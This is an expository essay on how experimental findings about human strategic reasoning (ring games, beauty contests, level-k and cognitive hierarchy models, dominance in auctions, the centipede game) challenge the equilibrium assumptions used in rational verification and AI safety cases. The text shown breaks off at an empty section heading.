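# How people depart from equilibrium play in experiments, and what this means for formal verification

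## What equilibrium-based verification assumes about people

Formal verification proves mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. Game theory studies decisions in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Since the late 2000s, computer scientists have combined the two to verify systems with several decision-makers, such as auctions, file-sharing networks and junctions where self-driving cars meet human drivers. Many of these proofs show that the requirement holds if everyone plays an equilibrium, which is roughly a situation in which nobody could do better by changing course alone.

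Equilibrium-based verification assumes that agents play equilibrium strategies. Programmers can build software that does this, but whether people do is an empirical question that experimenters have been studying since the 1950s. A safety case for an AI system (the structured argument that the system is safe enough to use) needs a model of the people around the system, because whether anyone is harmed depends partly on what those people do.

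### Three cars at a crossing

A game specifies the players, the actions available to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of three cars that reach an intersection at the same time. Each driver either proceeds or yields. Car 2's path crosses the paths of cars 1 and 3, which do not cross each other. A driver who gets through safely receives 5, and one who yields receives −5, or −10 if all three yield. In a collision, the driver with right of way loses 100 and a driver who should have yielded loses 1,000.

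A *strategy* is a complete plan for what to do in every situation the player might face. A *mixed* strategy leaves the choice to chance. A *belief* is the set of probabilities a player assigns to the others' actions, and a *best response* is an action with the highest expected payoff given that belief. Suppose driver 2 is certain that car 1 will yield and thinks that car 3 will yield with probability q. Driver 2's expected payoff is then 5q − 1000(1 − q) from proceeding and −10q − 5(1 − q) from yielding. Proceeding has the higher expected payoff only if q is above 995/1010, or about 98.5%.

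Suppose driver 2 can also reverse away from the junction, for a payoff of −50 whatever the others do. Yielding always gives driver 2 at least −10, so reversing is a *dominated action*, meaning that another action gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. No belief could make a dominated action a best response. A *weakly dominated* action is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Switching off the engine would be weakly dominated by yielding if it gave the same payoff as yielding when somebody else goes, and −12 when nobody does. A driver who is sure that somebody else will go expects the same payoff from both actions, so best response alone does not rule out switching off the engine.

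In a *Nash equilibrium* every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. The crossing has two equilibria in which nobody randomises. Either cars 1 and 3 proceed while car 2 yields, for payoffs of 5, −5 and 5, or car 2 proceeds while the other two yield, for −5, 5 and −5. The second is an equilibrium because driver 2 would drop from 5 to −10 by yielding, and driver 1 or 3 would crash by going, which is worse than the small loss from yielding. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which driver 1 always yields, driver 2 yields with probability 0.864, and driver 3 yields with probability 0.985, the point at which driver 2 does equally well by going or yielding. In this equilibrium drivers 2 and 3 both go, and collide, about once in 500 crossings.

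Those drivers all choose at the same moment. When players move in turn, a Nash equilibrium can include a plan that a player would do better not to carry out. Suppose an automated car either merges in front of a human driver or waits, and if it merges, the driver either brakes or keeps speed. If the car waits, its payoff is 0 and the driver's is 2. If it merges and the driver brakes, the payoffs are 2 and 1. If it merges and the driver keeps speed, each gets −100. It is a Nash equilibrium for the car to wait while the driver plans never to brake. The driver would do better to brake if the car merged, but the plan doesn't lower the driver's payoff because the car never merges.

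A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium that remains one from every point the game could reach, which rules out such empty threats. We find it by *backward induction*, starting from the last move and working back. Here, the driver would brake, since a payoff of 1 is better than −100, so the car merges, since 2 is better than 0.

### From model checking to equilibrium checking

Model checking is the most successful automatic form of verification. An engineer describes the system as a finite graph whose nodes are its possible states and whose edges are its possible steps. They write the requirement as a formula of temporal logic, which has operators for time. In linear temporal logic, or LTL, X means "in the next state", F "eventually", G "always" and U "until", so G ¬crash means that a crash never happens. The model checker either confirms that the formula holds or, in most practical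 tools, produces a run of the system that violates it.

Ordinary model checking of such a requirement covers every run the system could produce, including runs in which people behave absurdly. For some systems that is the right standard. Brice (2026), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, gives the example of a hospital lift, which should reach every requested floor even if a mischievous child keeps pressing button 1. But the standard is too strict for a self-driving car. If all other drivers might conspire to kill the passenger, Brice observes, the most rational course is to keep the car locked in a garage. A verifier therefore has to exclude some of the things people could do, and needs a principle for choosing which.

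*Rational verification* follows game theory in considering only the runs of a system that can arise in equilibrium. Its two central questions, set out in *Rational Verification* (Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2016), are whether a property holds in some Nash equilibrium of the system (*E-Nash*) and whether it holds in every one (*A-Nash*). At the crossing, "a collision never happens" passes E-Nash because neither of the equilibria without randomising contains a collision. It also passes A-Nash if the model doesn't let drivers randomise. If they can, it fails A-Nash, because the mixed equilibrium has one crash in 500.

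Wooldridge and colleagues analyze a file-sharing network with two agents. At each step, each agent either uploads or downloads, and a download succeeds only while the other agent is uploading. Both agents want successful downloads to keep recurring forever. Taking turns is an equilibrium in which both achieve this goal. If both always download, neither ever receives anything, but neither can change that alone, so this is also an equilibrium. The property "both agents keep succeeding" therefore holds in some equilibrium (E-Nash) but not in every equilibrium (A-Nash).

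An E-Nash result gives only weak support to a safety argument, because it doesn't ensure that people will settle on the good equilibrium. A-Nash is the natural form for a guarantee, but a claim about all of a game's equilibria is trivially true if the game has none. Brice presents a game in which the system always receives 0 but still passes the test "more than 1 in every subgame-perfect equilibrium", because the game has no such equilibrium. Brice proposes testing the system against responses that come as close to equilibrium as the game allows.

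### What goes into the tools and what comes out

In *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020) describe EVE, the Equilibrium Verification Environment, which answers both questions automatically. The user models each agent in a small programming language, specifying which variables the agent controls and how it may change them. The user also supplies a goal for each agent as an LTL formula and an LTL claim about the whole system. EVE then reports whether a Nash equilibrium exists and whether the claim holds in some or all equilibria. It can also write out a strategy for each agent. In EVE, each goal is either met or not met, and strategies are deterministic.

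PRISM-games can model chance and degrees of success. The PRISM developers released version 3.2.2 in January 2026. Its input is a *concurrent stochastic game*, which specifies a set of states, the choices players can make simultaneously in each state, the probabilities of moving to each next state, and rewards. A typical query is for the sum of two players' probabilities of reaching their respective goals in equilibrium. The output is either a number or a yes or no answer on whether a threshold is met, along with the strategies that achieve the result.

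For such queries, the tool looks for equilibria that hold in every state, and if there are several, it uses a rule to select one. Kwiatkowska and colleagues offer two rules, which select the equilibrium with the largest sum of payoffs or the one with the smallest difference between payoffs. At the crossing, the equilibrium in which cars 1 and 3 go has the largest sum. Using either rule adds a further assumption, that the players would all arrive at the equilibrium it selects.

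Recent extensions have relaxed other parts of the model. He and Parker (2026), in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, let the user give an interval for any transition probability that isn't known exactly, and verify against the worst case within the intervals. The method accounts for uncertainty about the effects of actions, but still assumes that players choose their actions according to a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

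*Rational Verification with Quantitative Probabilistic Goals* (Hyland, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) uses "bounded rationality" in a narrow sense, to describe players whose strategies have a limited number of memory states. In equilibrium, such a player still picks the exact best response among the strategies that fit into that memory.

### Software agents and human beings

The early papers were written with software in mind. *Rational Synthesis* (Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig, 2009), which is about constructing correct systems automatically rather than checking finished ones, defines rational agents as "agents that act to achieve their own objectives". It points out that a Nash equilibrium is stable only if the players assume that the others will stick to it, and defends this assumption with an example from engineering. A programmer who implements a standard from an authority such as IEEE,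 the engineers' association, tends to expect other programs to follow the same standard, which is a reasonable expectation of programs.

Wooldridge and colleagues likewise define agents as software components that pursue goals delegated by their owners. An agent "is judged to be correct if it acts rationally". Rationality is therefore a specification, and a program that fails to best-respond has a bug that somebody can fix. Yet their motivating example involves people. Auctions on eBay end at a fixed deadline, and bidders hold back until the last possible moment, a practice known as sniping. A designer who ignored the bidders' strategic concerns would not have foreseen it. Wooldridge and colleagues also argue that some behaviours which are possible in principle "will never arise in practice", because no rational choice leads to them. This is close to a tautology for a program that optimises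 correctly, but for human bidders it is a prediction that could be wrong.

Later work included people explicitly. In *Rational Verification*, a survey by Abate, Gutierrez and colleagues, the agents are still software, but they "may interact with humans". *As Soon as Possible but Rationally* (2024) includes human operators among the components of its systems. In *Stochastic Games for User Journeys*, Kobialka, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) learned game models of how users move through a service and analysed them with PRISM-games. *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games*, by Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023), makes the fullest argument for including people. It argues that a working model of how a human will behave may be impossible to write, but that identifying what the human wants may be easier, and that a system usually has to be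 correct only when the people in it act in line with what they want.

The argument is attractive but incomplete, because an objective alone does not predict an action. The verifier must also assume that the person finds the best way to achieve the objective, judges the other players correctly, and continues to do both. *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (2020) states the condition more carefully, saying that it is reasonable to stop assuming a hostile environment when the environment is rational "and its objective is known". When the environment is a person, the verifier needs evidence of both their rationality and their objective.

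### Six assumptions in one

*Reconciling Rationality and Stochasticity* (2016) calls computer processes "fully rational agents". It divides game theory's rationality hypothesis into four parts: clear objectives, awareness of the alternatives, sound expectations and coherent choice. Experiments can divide the equilibrium assumption further, into six parts that may fail separately.

1. The payoffs in the model are the player's real motives.
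2. Players best-respond to their beliefs.
3. Players expect others to best-respond, expect others to expect it, and so on to any depth. The usual measure is the *order of rationality*: a first-order player best-responds, a second-order player also believes that the others do, and so on upwards.
4. Players' beliefs about how the others will play are correct.
5. Players look ahead to the end of the game.
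6. Behaviour is stable over time.

Changing a single payoff can show how much the analysis depends on (1). To represent a reckless driver, Kwiatkowska and colleagues change driver 2's payoff for the outcome in which all three cars proceed, from −1,000 to −4.5. If the other two go, driver 2 now prefers crashing (−4.5) to yielding (−5). The outcome in which cars 1 and 3 go first is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and the rule of choosing the equilibrium with the largest sum of payoffs now selects the one in which both wait for car 2. A verifier who kept the old payoff would send cars 1 and 3 into the junction, where driver 2's best response would be to go too, causing a crash.

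Neither of parts (3) and (4) implies the other, though they are easy to confuse. People can reason perfectly about one another and still predict one another wrongly. Suppose that, at the original crossing, drivers 1 and 3 expect the equilibrium in which they go, while driver 2 expects the one in which car 2 goes. All three best-respond to their own expectations and take the others to be rational to any depth, but their cars collide. Conversely, drivers who know from habit who goes first at a particular junction can play an equilibrium there without any theory of why the others act as they do.

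The three kinds of reasoning therefore ask for different things.

| Part | Avoiding dominated actions | Nash equilibrium | Subgame-perfect equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1) Real motives | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (2) Best response | Yes | Yes | Yes, at every point the game could reach |
| (3) Expecting it of others | Only for repeated elimination | Not by definition | Yes, if players get there by backward induction |
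| (4) Correct beliefs | No | Yes | Yes, even about moves that nobody makes |
| (5) Looking ahead | Not in one-move games | From the start of the game | From every point |
| (6) Stability | Motives and best response only | Yes, for a system that keeps running | Yes, for a system that keeps running |

Dominance-based reasoning requires the fewest assumptions. To conclude that driver 2 will not reverse, a verifier needs (1) and (2) but no assumption about what driver 2 expects. The verifier can go further by deleting the dominated actions and looking for actions that have become dominated in the smaller game. Each further round requires one more order of rationality, because the players must believe that the others have made the earlier deletions. Even in the first round, deleting weakly dominated actions requires the extra premise that the player gives some probability to everything the others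 might do.

Subgame perfection assumes the most about people. In the merging example, the car's strategy depends on what the driver would do after a merge, so the argument assumes that the driver is rational and that the car's designer correctly believes this. A game of ten successive moves involves ten such steps, each a belief about the beliefs of whoever moves next. Some of these beliefs concern points that play never reaches, so experience cannot correct them. Brice and colleagues prefer subgame perfection for sequential games because it removes empty threats, which is a good reason if the players are programs, but with human players it also requires the verifier to assume more without proof.

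Part (6) makes little difference in a game that people play once. It matters in verification because the runs of a temporal-logic model go on forever, while the strategies on which the proof depends stay fixed. A strategy may react to what has happened, but only in ways that the proof has already taken into account. A person who gets bored or finds a better approach partway through has switched to a different strategy. Abate and colleagues say that agents that update their strategies by learning are likely to require new techniques. An argument from dominated actions depends less on part (6), because it still holds when people's beliefs change, provided that their motives last and the action stays dominated in the game as a whole.

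## How far people reason about one another

Someone playing a game for the first time hasn't seen how other people play it, so they have to reason their way to an equilibrium, one order of rationality at a time. Economists call choices made without feedback *initial play*. An experimenter can learn little from one choice in an ordinary game about how many steps of reasoning a player took, because a player who picks the equilibrium action may have worked it out or may just have liked its large payoffs.

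### Four players in a ring

*Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (Kneeland, 2015) uses games in which four players form a ring. Each player chooses one of three actions, and each player's payoff depends on their own action and that of the next player in the ring, with player 1 following player 4. But one of player 4's actions pays more than the other two whatever player 1 does, so player 4 only needs to be rational to choose it. Player 3 has to predict player 4's choice, which takes second-order rationality. Player 2 has to predict what player 3 will predict, which takes third-order rationality, and player 1 needs fourth-order rationality.

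Each subject played all four positions in two such games. The games differed only in player 4's payoffs, which made *a* player 4's dominant action in one game and *c* in the other. This changes the equilibrium action at every position, but someone in position 1 has a reason to respond only if they think along the chain as far as player 4. Kneeland assumed that people who stop short of player 4 choose the same action in both games, because the payoffs they have considered are the same. The table shows the pattern this implies for each order of rationality.

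| Highest order reached | As player 4 | As player 3 | As player 2 | As player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | *a*, then *c* | No change | No change | No change |
| Second | *a*, then *c* | *a*, then *b* | No change | No change |
| Third | *a*, then *c* | *a*, then *b* | *b*, then *a* | No change |
| Fourth or higher | *a*, then *c* | *a*, then *b* | *b*, then *a* | *a*, then *c* |

Kneeland (2015) estimated that 93% of subjects were at least first-order rational, 71% at least second-order, 44% at least third-order and 22% at least fourth-order. In the individual choices listed in the *Supplement to “Identifying Higher-Order Rationality”*, 79 of the 116 subjects match one of the predicted patterns on all eight choices, which a person choosing at random would do about once in 164 attempts. Subjects had to spend at least 90 seconds on each game and learned nothing about anyone else's choices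 until the end, so they had time to think but could not learn from experience.

These orders are high for the field. In earlier experiments with payoff tables, only 4% to 21% of subjects behaved like third-order players or better. Jin (2016), in *Essays on Behavioral and Experimental Game Theory*, suspected that the payoffs Kneeland chose were part of the reason. In one of the two games, the equilibrium rows for players 1, 2 and 3 also had the largest sum of payoffs, and people who aren't thinking about the other players tend to choose such rows. In Kneeland's main treatment, 82.5% of subjects chose the equilibrium action as player 1 in that game, but only 41.3% did in the other.

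Jin ran new ring games with different payoffs. When the equilibrium rows no longer had the largest sums, the results barely changed, and over 40% of subjects still reached the third order. But when some equilibrium rows had the smallest sums and contained zeros, only 10% did, even though the games required the same number of reasoning steps. In the same sessions, 99% of subjects chose the dominant action as player 4, so the unattractive payoffs had disrupted their reasoning about others but not their ability to spot a dominant row.

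Kneeland's assumption that people whose reasoning stops short choose the same action twice is also open to doubt. Subjects' choices matched it more than 80% of the time in the original data, but less than 60% of the time in Jin's. *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games* (Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Lim and Xiong in which up to 77% of people who played Kneeland's games several times chose different actions at least once.

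Cerigioni and colleagues also warn that the ring's layout may prompt people to reason in steps when they otherwise wouldn't, because its four tables form the chain that a player has to reason through. To test this, they designed a two-player game that takes the same four steps to solve but hides the chain. Each player receives one or two messages, which determine that player's payoff table, and is often unsure which table the other player has. They gave both kinds of game, along with some simpler ones, to 229 engineering students in Madrid. Of the 48 students who had shown no sign of second-order reasoning in at least two of the simpler games, 20.8% were classified as fourth-order reasoners based on the ring games, compared with 8.3% based on the message games. Students who played the ring games first also did better in the message games.

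A verifier can treat Kneeland's 93% as roughly accurate, at least for dominant actions that people can see in a table. The 44% and 22% are better read as what people can manage when someone has laid the problem out for them in order, which rarely happens in traffic or auctions.

### Two thirds of the average

Most of what economists know about depth of reasoning comes from a simpler game. Everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to p times the average wins a fixed prize. The game is called the *beauty contest* because John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers won by choosing the faces that other readers would choose.

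When p = 2/3, the target cannot exceed 66.7, because the average cannot exceed 100. Any guess above 66.7 is therefore weakly dominated by 66.7. If nobody guesses above 66.7, the target cannot exceed two thirds of 66.7, or 44.4, so a player who believes that the others are rational will guess at most 44.4. A player who also believes that the others think everyone is rational will guess at most 29.6. After k rounds of this reasoning, the limit is 100 × (2/3)^k, which falls below 1 at the twelfth round. The only number that survives every round is 0, so everyone choosing 0 is the unique equilibrium.

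Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, tried this on groups of 15 to 18 students and paid the winner of each round 20 Deutschmarks. With p = 2/3, the average guess in the first round was about 37 and the median was 33. Nobody chose 0. About 10% chose a number above 67, which could not be the target whatever the others did. The remaining guesses bunched around 33 and 22, which are two thirds of 50 and two thirds of 33. When Nagel set p to 1/2 instead, the average fell to about 27 and the median to 17, and guesses bunched near 25 and 12.5. This shift with p is good evidence that people were calculating rather than choosing favourite numbers.

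The same groups played four rounds and heard the results after each one. The median fell from round to round, towards the equilibrium. Nagel found that the usual depth of reasoning stayed near two steps when measured from the previous round's average instead of from 50, so people mostly weren't reasoning more deeply as they gained experience. If everyone takes exactly two steps from an average of 37, the next average is about 16, and the ones after that are about 7 and 3. The averages approach 0 because the starting point drops each round. Simple rules for learning from feedback can produce the same decline.

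### Level-k and cognitive hierarchy

Nagel's result led to the *level-k model*, which Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson developed at about the same time. A level-0 player does not think strategically. In the beauty contest, modellers usually assume that level 0 picks any number with equal probability, so that the average level-0 guess is 50. A level-1 player best-responds to the belief that everyone else is level 0, a level-2 player to the belief that everyone else is level 1, and so on. Writing x(k) for the guess of a level-k player and ignoring the small effect of one's own guess on the average,

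x(k) = p × x(k − 1) = 50 × p^k.

For p = 2/3, this gives 50, 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8 for levels 0 to 3. Players from level 1 up are rational in the sense that they best-respond to their beliefs, but those beliefs are wrong because each player assumes that all the others think exactly one step less.

That is an odd thing to believe, especially for a high-level player who has noticed that people differ. The *cognitive hierarchy model*, from a 2004 paper by Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong, replaces it with a belief in a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of players at each level follows a Poisson distribution, which has a single parameter τ, the mean number of steps:

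f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!

A level-k player believes that everyone else is at a lower level and knows the relative sizes of those levels. The player therefore assigns each level h below k the probability f(h) / [f(0) + … + f(k − 1)] and best-responds to that mixture. Camerer, Ho and Chong fitted τ separately to each group of beauty-contest players and obtained a median estimate of 1.61. With τ = 1.61 and p = 2/3, the two models compare as follows.

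| Level | Share of players (τ = 1.61) | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50 (average) | 50 (average) |
| 1 | 32% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 26% | 22.2 | 26.5 |
| 3 | 14% | 14.8 | 23.6 |
| 4 | 6% | 9.9 | 22.4 |

A level-2 player expects level-0 and level-1 players in the ratio 1 to 1.61, so the average they expect is 0.383 × 50 + 0.617 × 33.3 = 39.7. Two thirds of that is 26.5.

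The two models make different predictions for people who reason many steps ahead. Their guesses approach 0 in the level-k model, but settle just below 22 in the cognitive hierarchy model, because sophisticated players have nearly accurate beliefs about a mostly unsophisticated population, and two thirds of that population's true average is about 22. Researchers don't expect people to follow either model exactly, so they usually add noise when fitting the models, often in the form of quantal response, where better actions are more likely but none is certain.

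Each person in a beauty contest chooses only one number, so a guess of 22 might come from two steps of reasoning or be arbitrary. Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford tried to remove this ambiguity in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games* (2006) by having subjects play 16 different two-person games without feedback. In each game, a player had a range of allowed guesses and a personal target, and earned more the closer their guess was to the target multiplied by their partner's guess.

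Suppose that your range is 100 to 500 and your target is 0.7, while your partner's range is 300 to 900 and their target is 1.3. As a level-1 player, you would take the middle of your partner's range, 600, and guess 0.7 times that, or 420. As a level-2 player, you would expect a level-1 partner to guess 1.3 times the middle of your range, or 390, so you would guess 0.7 times that, or 273. The two rules give different numbers for other ranges and targets. If a person's guesses repeatedly match these numbers, it is very unlikely to be an accident.

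Of 88 subjects, 43 made exactly the guesses of one type in at least 7 of the 16 games. Of these 43, 20 were level 1, 12 were level 2, 3 were level 3 and 8 played the equilibrium. This is the most direct evidence that some people think the way the level-k model describes, though about half of the subjects did not fit any type so closely.

The predictions of both models depend heavily on how level-0 players are assumed to act, which the theory doesn't specify. An even spread over all the actions seems reasonable when players choose numbers between 0 and 100, but researchers have assumed other starting points in other games, such as whichever action stands out most. In a game like the three-car crossing, the choice can reverse every prediction. If level-0 drivers toss a coin, level-1 drivers yield because going would risk a crash, and level-2 drivers go because they expect the others to yield.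 If level-0 drivers always yield, level-1 drivers go and level-2 drivers yield. A verifier therefore can't predict who will enter the junction from the drivers' levels alone.

A guess can also overstate a player's order of rationality. A guess of 33 is consistent with second-order rationality because it is below 44.4 and so survives two rounds of elimination. But a level-1 player also guesses 33, without considering whether anyone else is rational. Cerigioni and colleagues found that this confusion is common. They classed 52 students as first-order rational at best from their play in ring and message games, but 84.6% of them as second-order or above from their guesses in the beauty contest with p = 2/3.

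### When the equilibrium is a losing number

Nagel's subjects were students with a few minutes to think and a small prize to win. In 1997 three publications invited their readers to play the game: the *Financial Times*, the Spanish business daily *Expansión* and the German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*. Readers had one to two weeks to answer, and the prizes included two business-class air tickets to New York or Chicago. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) compared the 7,900 entries with the laboratory entries.

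| Publication | Entries | Average guess | Winning number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Financial Times* | 1,476 | 18.9 | 13 |
| *Expansión* | 3,696 | 25.5 | 17.0 |
| *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* | 2,728 | 22.1 | 14.7 |

The averages were well below Nagel's 37, but the most popular numbers were again 33 and 22. The only new peak was at the equilibrium of 0, chosen by about 13% of readers and by 20% to 40% of game theorists in separate sessions. Very few people stopped between the third step and 0. People who saw the pattern tended to follow it to the end.

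Nagel and colleagues took a random sample of 50 entries to *Spektrum* whose writers had explained the reasoning that leads to the equilibrium of 0. Only 21 of the 50 submitted a number between 0 and 1. The other 29 chose a higher number because they doubted that everyone else would reach the equilibrium. They were right, but most of them still guessed below 10 and so overestimated how far their fellow readers would reason.

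The readers who came closest tested the game on other people instead of relying on theory. Twenty-one *Spektrum* entrants mentioned that they had first tried it on friends, relatives or school classes. Half of them chose a number between 12 and 17, compared with 14% of entrants overall. One of them ran an internet contest with 150 participants, in which the winning number was 14.81, and then entered 14.2 in the *Spektrum* contest. The winning *Spektrum* entry was 14.7.

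In this game, even a flawless reasoner does badly by playing the equilibrium unless the other players are flawless too. This is a problem for any proof that requires the human to play an equilibrium strategy, because a person who departs from the equilibrium may be best-responding to a more accurate model of the other players than the verifier has.

### Does a person have a level?

In *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (2015), Sotiris Georganas, Paul Healy and Roberto Weber tested whether a person's level is a stable trait. If it were, a designer could measure a system's users once and predict their play from then on. The same people played guessing games like those of Costa-Gomes and Crawford, and undercutting games, in which it pays to choose a number slightly below the opponent's. A person's level in one family of games had no correlation with their level in the other. Knowing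 which of two people reasoned further in the guessing games also didn't help predict which of them would do so in the undercutting games. Levels were fairly consistent within one family but not within the other.

One possible reason is that a level reflects both how far people can reason and how far they expect their opponents to reason. Their expectations may vary with the game even if their ability does not. Later experimenters tried to hold expectations constant by having subjects play against computers described to them as fully rational. More people then chose equilibrium actions. About 38% of subjects showed the same order of rationality in ring games and in guessing games, more than chance would predict. When the opponents' moves came from records of human play, the agreement between the two games was no better than chance.

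This result is more hopeful, but 38% is modest, and the stability came mainly from people at the bottom and top of the scale. Those at the second and third orders still changed levels. I would not base a safety case on a user's measured level, and the evidence suggests that we need to measure even the distribution of levels again for each kind of game.

### Unable or unwilling

Two people can make the same second-order choice for different reasons. One cannot reason any further, while the other could but sees no point because they don't expect the opponent to do so. This difference matters to a designer because telling people that the others are rational can change the behaviour only of those who are able to use the information.

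Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023), in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, looked for people who reason about how another player chooses but doubt that the player is fully rational. They used pairs of ring games in which the player with the dominant action has the same rows of payoffs in both games, but with different labels. If that player has any consistent method of choosing, even an irrational one such as picking a row containing a 6 because 6 is a lucky number, the player will choose the same row under its new label. A neighbour who thinks the player has no method has no reason to change action between the games. A neighbour who does change, but not to the equilibrium action, has evidently thought about the player's method and doubted that it was fully rational.

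Even slight doubt about whether a player is rational can give their neighbour reason to depart from equilibrium. In one of the games, if the player is rational, the neighbour earns 16 from the equilibrium action and 14 from an alternative. If the player instead follows the lucky number, the neighbour earns 2 from the equilibrium action and 20 from the alternative. The equilibrium action is therefore better only if the neighbour is more than 90% sure that the player is rational.

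At least 60% of subjects kept reasoning about their opponents past the point where they stopped trusting them to be rational, so limited ability cannot explain why they stopped there. These subjects also earned more on average than the rest. To check that these subjects were not just making mistakes, Friedenberg and Kneeland changed only the payoffs of the player with the dominant action. The pattern of choices changed, which careless clicking would not explain. The choices of 88% of subjects fitted a model in which people expect others either to be rational or to follow rules of thumb, such as choosing the row with the largest sum.

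Jin found more evidence of limited ability. In some of Jin's ring games, players moved in turn. These games were arranged so that a person needed an extra step of reasoning to act on the same belief about the others. People held back only by their beliefs should manage the extra step, while people at the limit of their ability should fail. In the later paper *Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?*, more than half of the level-2 and level-3 subjects were at their limit. They also scored lower on a test of cognitive reflection, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers.

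Bayer and Renou (2016), in *Logical Omniscience at the Laboratory*, measured ability more directly, with a computerised logic puzzle called the dirty faces game. Each player can see whether the others' faces are dirty but not their own, and has to work out whether their own is dirty from what the others do or fail to do. The other players were computers that reasoned perfectly, so subjects had no cause to doubt the others' reasoning. On average, people managed two to three steps of reasoning.

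These findings are compatible. Friedenberg and Kneeland counted people who can reason about an opponent but do not trust the opponent to be rational, while Jin counted people who fail at the next calculation, and one person can belong to both groups. Both obstacles are common, so removing all doubt about the other players would bring behaviour closer to equilibrium, but most people would still fall short in a game that takes more than about three steps to solve.

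### Missing a dominant action

Even an argument from dominance fails if people overlook the dominant action. In the ring games, where the dominant row is visibly better in every column, 95% to 99% of people chose it. People do much worse when they have to discover the dominance themselves.

In a two-player beauty contest with p = 2/3, the lower of two different guesses always wins. If the guesses are 20 and 60, for example, the average is 40 and the target is 26.7, which is closer to 20. Choosing 0 therefore never loses and is weakly dominant, so players don't need to think about how their opponent reasons. In *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior?* (2007), Grosskopf and Nagel used this difference between the two-player game and the larger one to separate people who doubt others' rationality from people whose own rationality is limited. If doubt about others were the only reason people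 chose numbers above 0, everyone would choose 0 against a single opponent. In a companion paper, *The Two-Person Beauty Contest* (2008), they report that about 10% of students did, compared with 37% of economists and psychologists at academic conferences.

Auctions are a more practical example. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder who values the item at $10 can do no better than to bid $10. Raising the bid to $12 makes a difference only if the best rival bid is between $10 and $12, and then the bidder pays more than the item is worth to them. But in laboratory auctions of this kind that John Kagel and Dan Levin reported in 1993, most bids were above the bidder's value and only about three in ten were close to it.

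People do far better in an auction where the price rises on a clock and bidders drop out than in a second-price sealed-bid auction. In theory the two formats are equivalent, since staying in until the price reaches $10 is the same plan as bidding $10. Shengwu Li explained the difference in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017) with a stricter kind of dominance. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, from the first point where it differs from any alternative, the worst possible outcome of following it is at least as good as the best possible outcome of deviating.

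In the clock auction, a bidder who values the item at $10 and stays in at $8, planning to leave at $10, will at worst gain nothing. Leaving at $8 always gains nothing, so the bidder can see that staying is right without considering what anyone else will do. In the sealed-bid format, a bid of $10 may gain nothing, whereas a bid of $12 could win the item for $1. To see that $10 is still the better bid, the bidder has to compare the two bids separately for each set of bids the rivals might make.

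Li's experiments supported the distinction between dominant and obviously dominant strategies. Subjects bid much closer to the dominant strategy in clock auctions than in sealed-bid auctions. Li also compared two ways of allocating prizes to people in order of priority. When subjects submitted ranked lists in advance, ranking the prizes truthfully was dominant but not obviously so, and 36% of games ended differently from what dominant strategies would have produced. When subjects took turns picking from the remaining prizes, the figure was 7%.

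At the three-car crossing, yielding obviously dominates reversing away, because the worst payoff from yielding (−10) is better than the −50 from reversing. Yielding does not obviously dominate switching off the engine, which can give a payoff of −5. A verifier who deletes both actions from the model is therefore much better justified in deleting reversing than in deleting switching off the engine.

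## Why players keep passing in the centipede game

In ring games and beauty contests, everyone chooses once. When players take turns, subgame-perfect equilibrium requires them to reason from the last move back to the first. Economists usually use the *centipede game*, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981, to test whether people do this. Two players face a pile of money split into a larger and a smaller share. On each turn, a player can take the larger share, which ends the game, or pass, which gives the other player the same choice. In the usual version, the pile grows with every pass. The name comes from a later variant with 100 moves.

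### A pile that doubles

McKelvey and Palfrey ran the first experiment, reported in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992). In their six-move game, the pile starts at 50 cents and doubles each time a player passes.

| Move | Who chooses | Player 1 gets if the chooser takes | Player 2 gets if the chooser takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| 2 | Player 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
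| 3 | Player 1 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| 4 | Player 2 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| 5 | Player 1 | $6.40 | $1.60 |
| 6 | Player 2 | $3.20 | $12.80 |
| Nobody takes | | $25.60 | $6.40 |

At move 6, player 2 gets $12.80 by taking and $6.40 by passing, so player 2 takes. At move 5, player 1 therefore gets $6.40 by taking and only $3.20 by passing, and also takes. By the same reasoning, taking pays more at every earlier move: $3.20 against $1.60 at move 4, $1.60 against $0.80 at move 3, $0.80 against $0.40 at move 2, and $0.40 against $0.20 at move 1. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, player 1 therefore takes at the first move, getting $0.40 and leaving player 2 with $0.10. If both players passed at every move, each would earn 64 times as much. Player 1 also takes at the first move in every other Nash equilibrium.

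McKelvey and Palfrey also ran a four-move game and a high-stakes version of it with payoffs four times as large. Subjects played up to ten games, each against a new opponent. According to EconPort, an online library of experimental economics, player 1 took on the first move in about 7% of the four-move games, 1% of the six-move games and 15% of the high-stakes games. *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games* (Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola, 2016) reports that 37 of 662 games stopped at the first move and 23 went to the end. Players became more likely to take as the pile grew.

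### What Aumann's theorem implies

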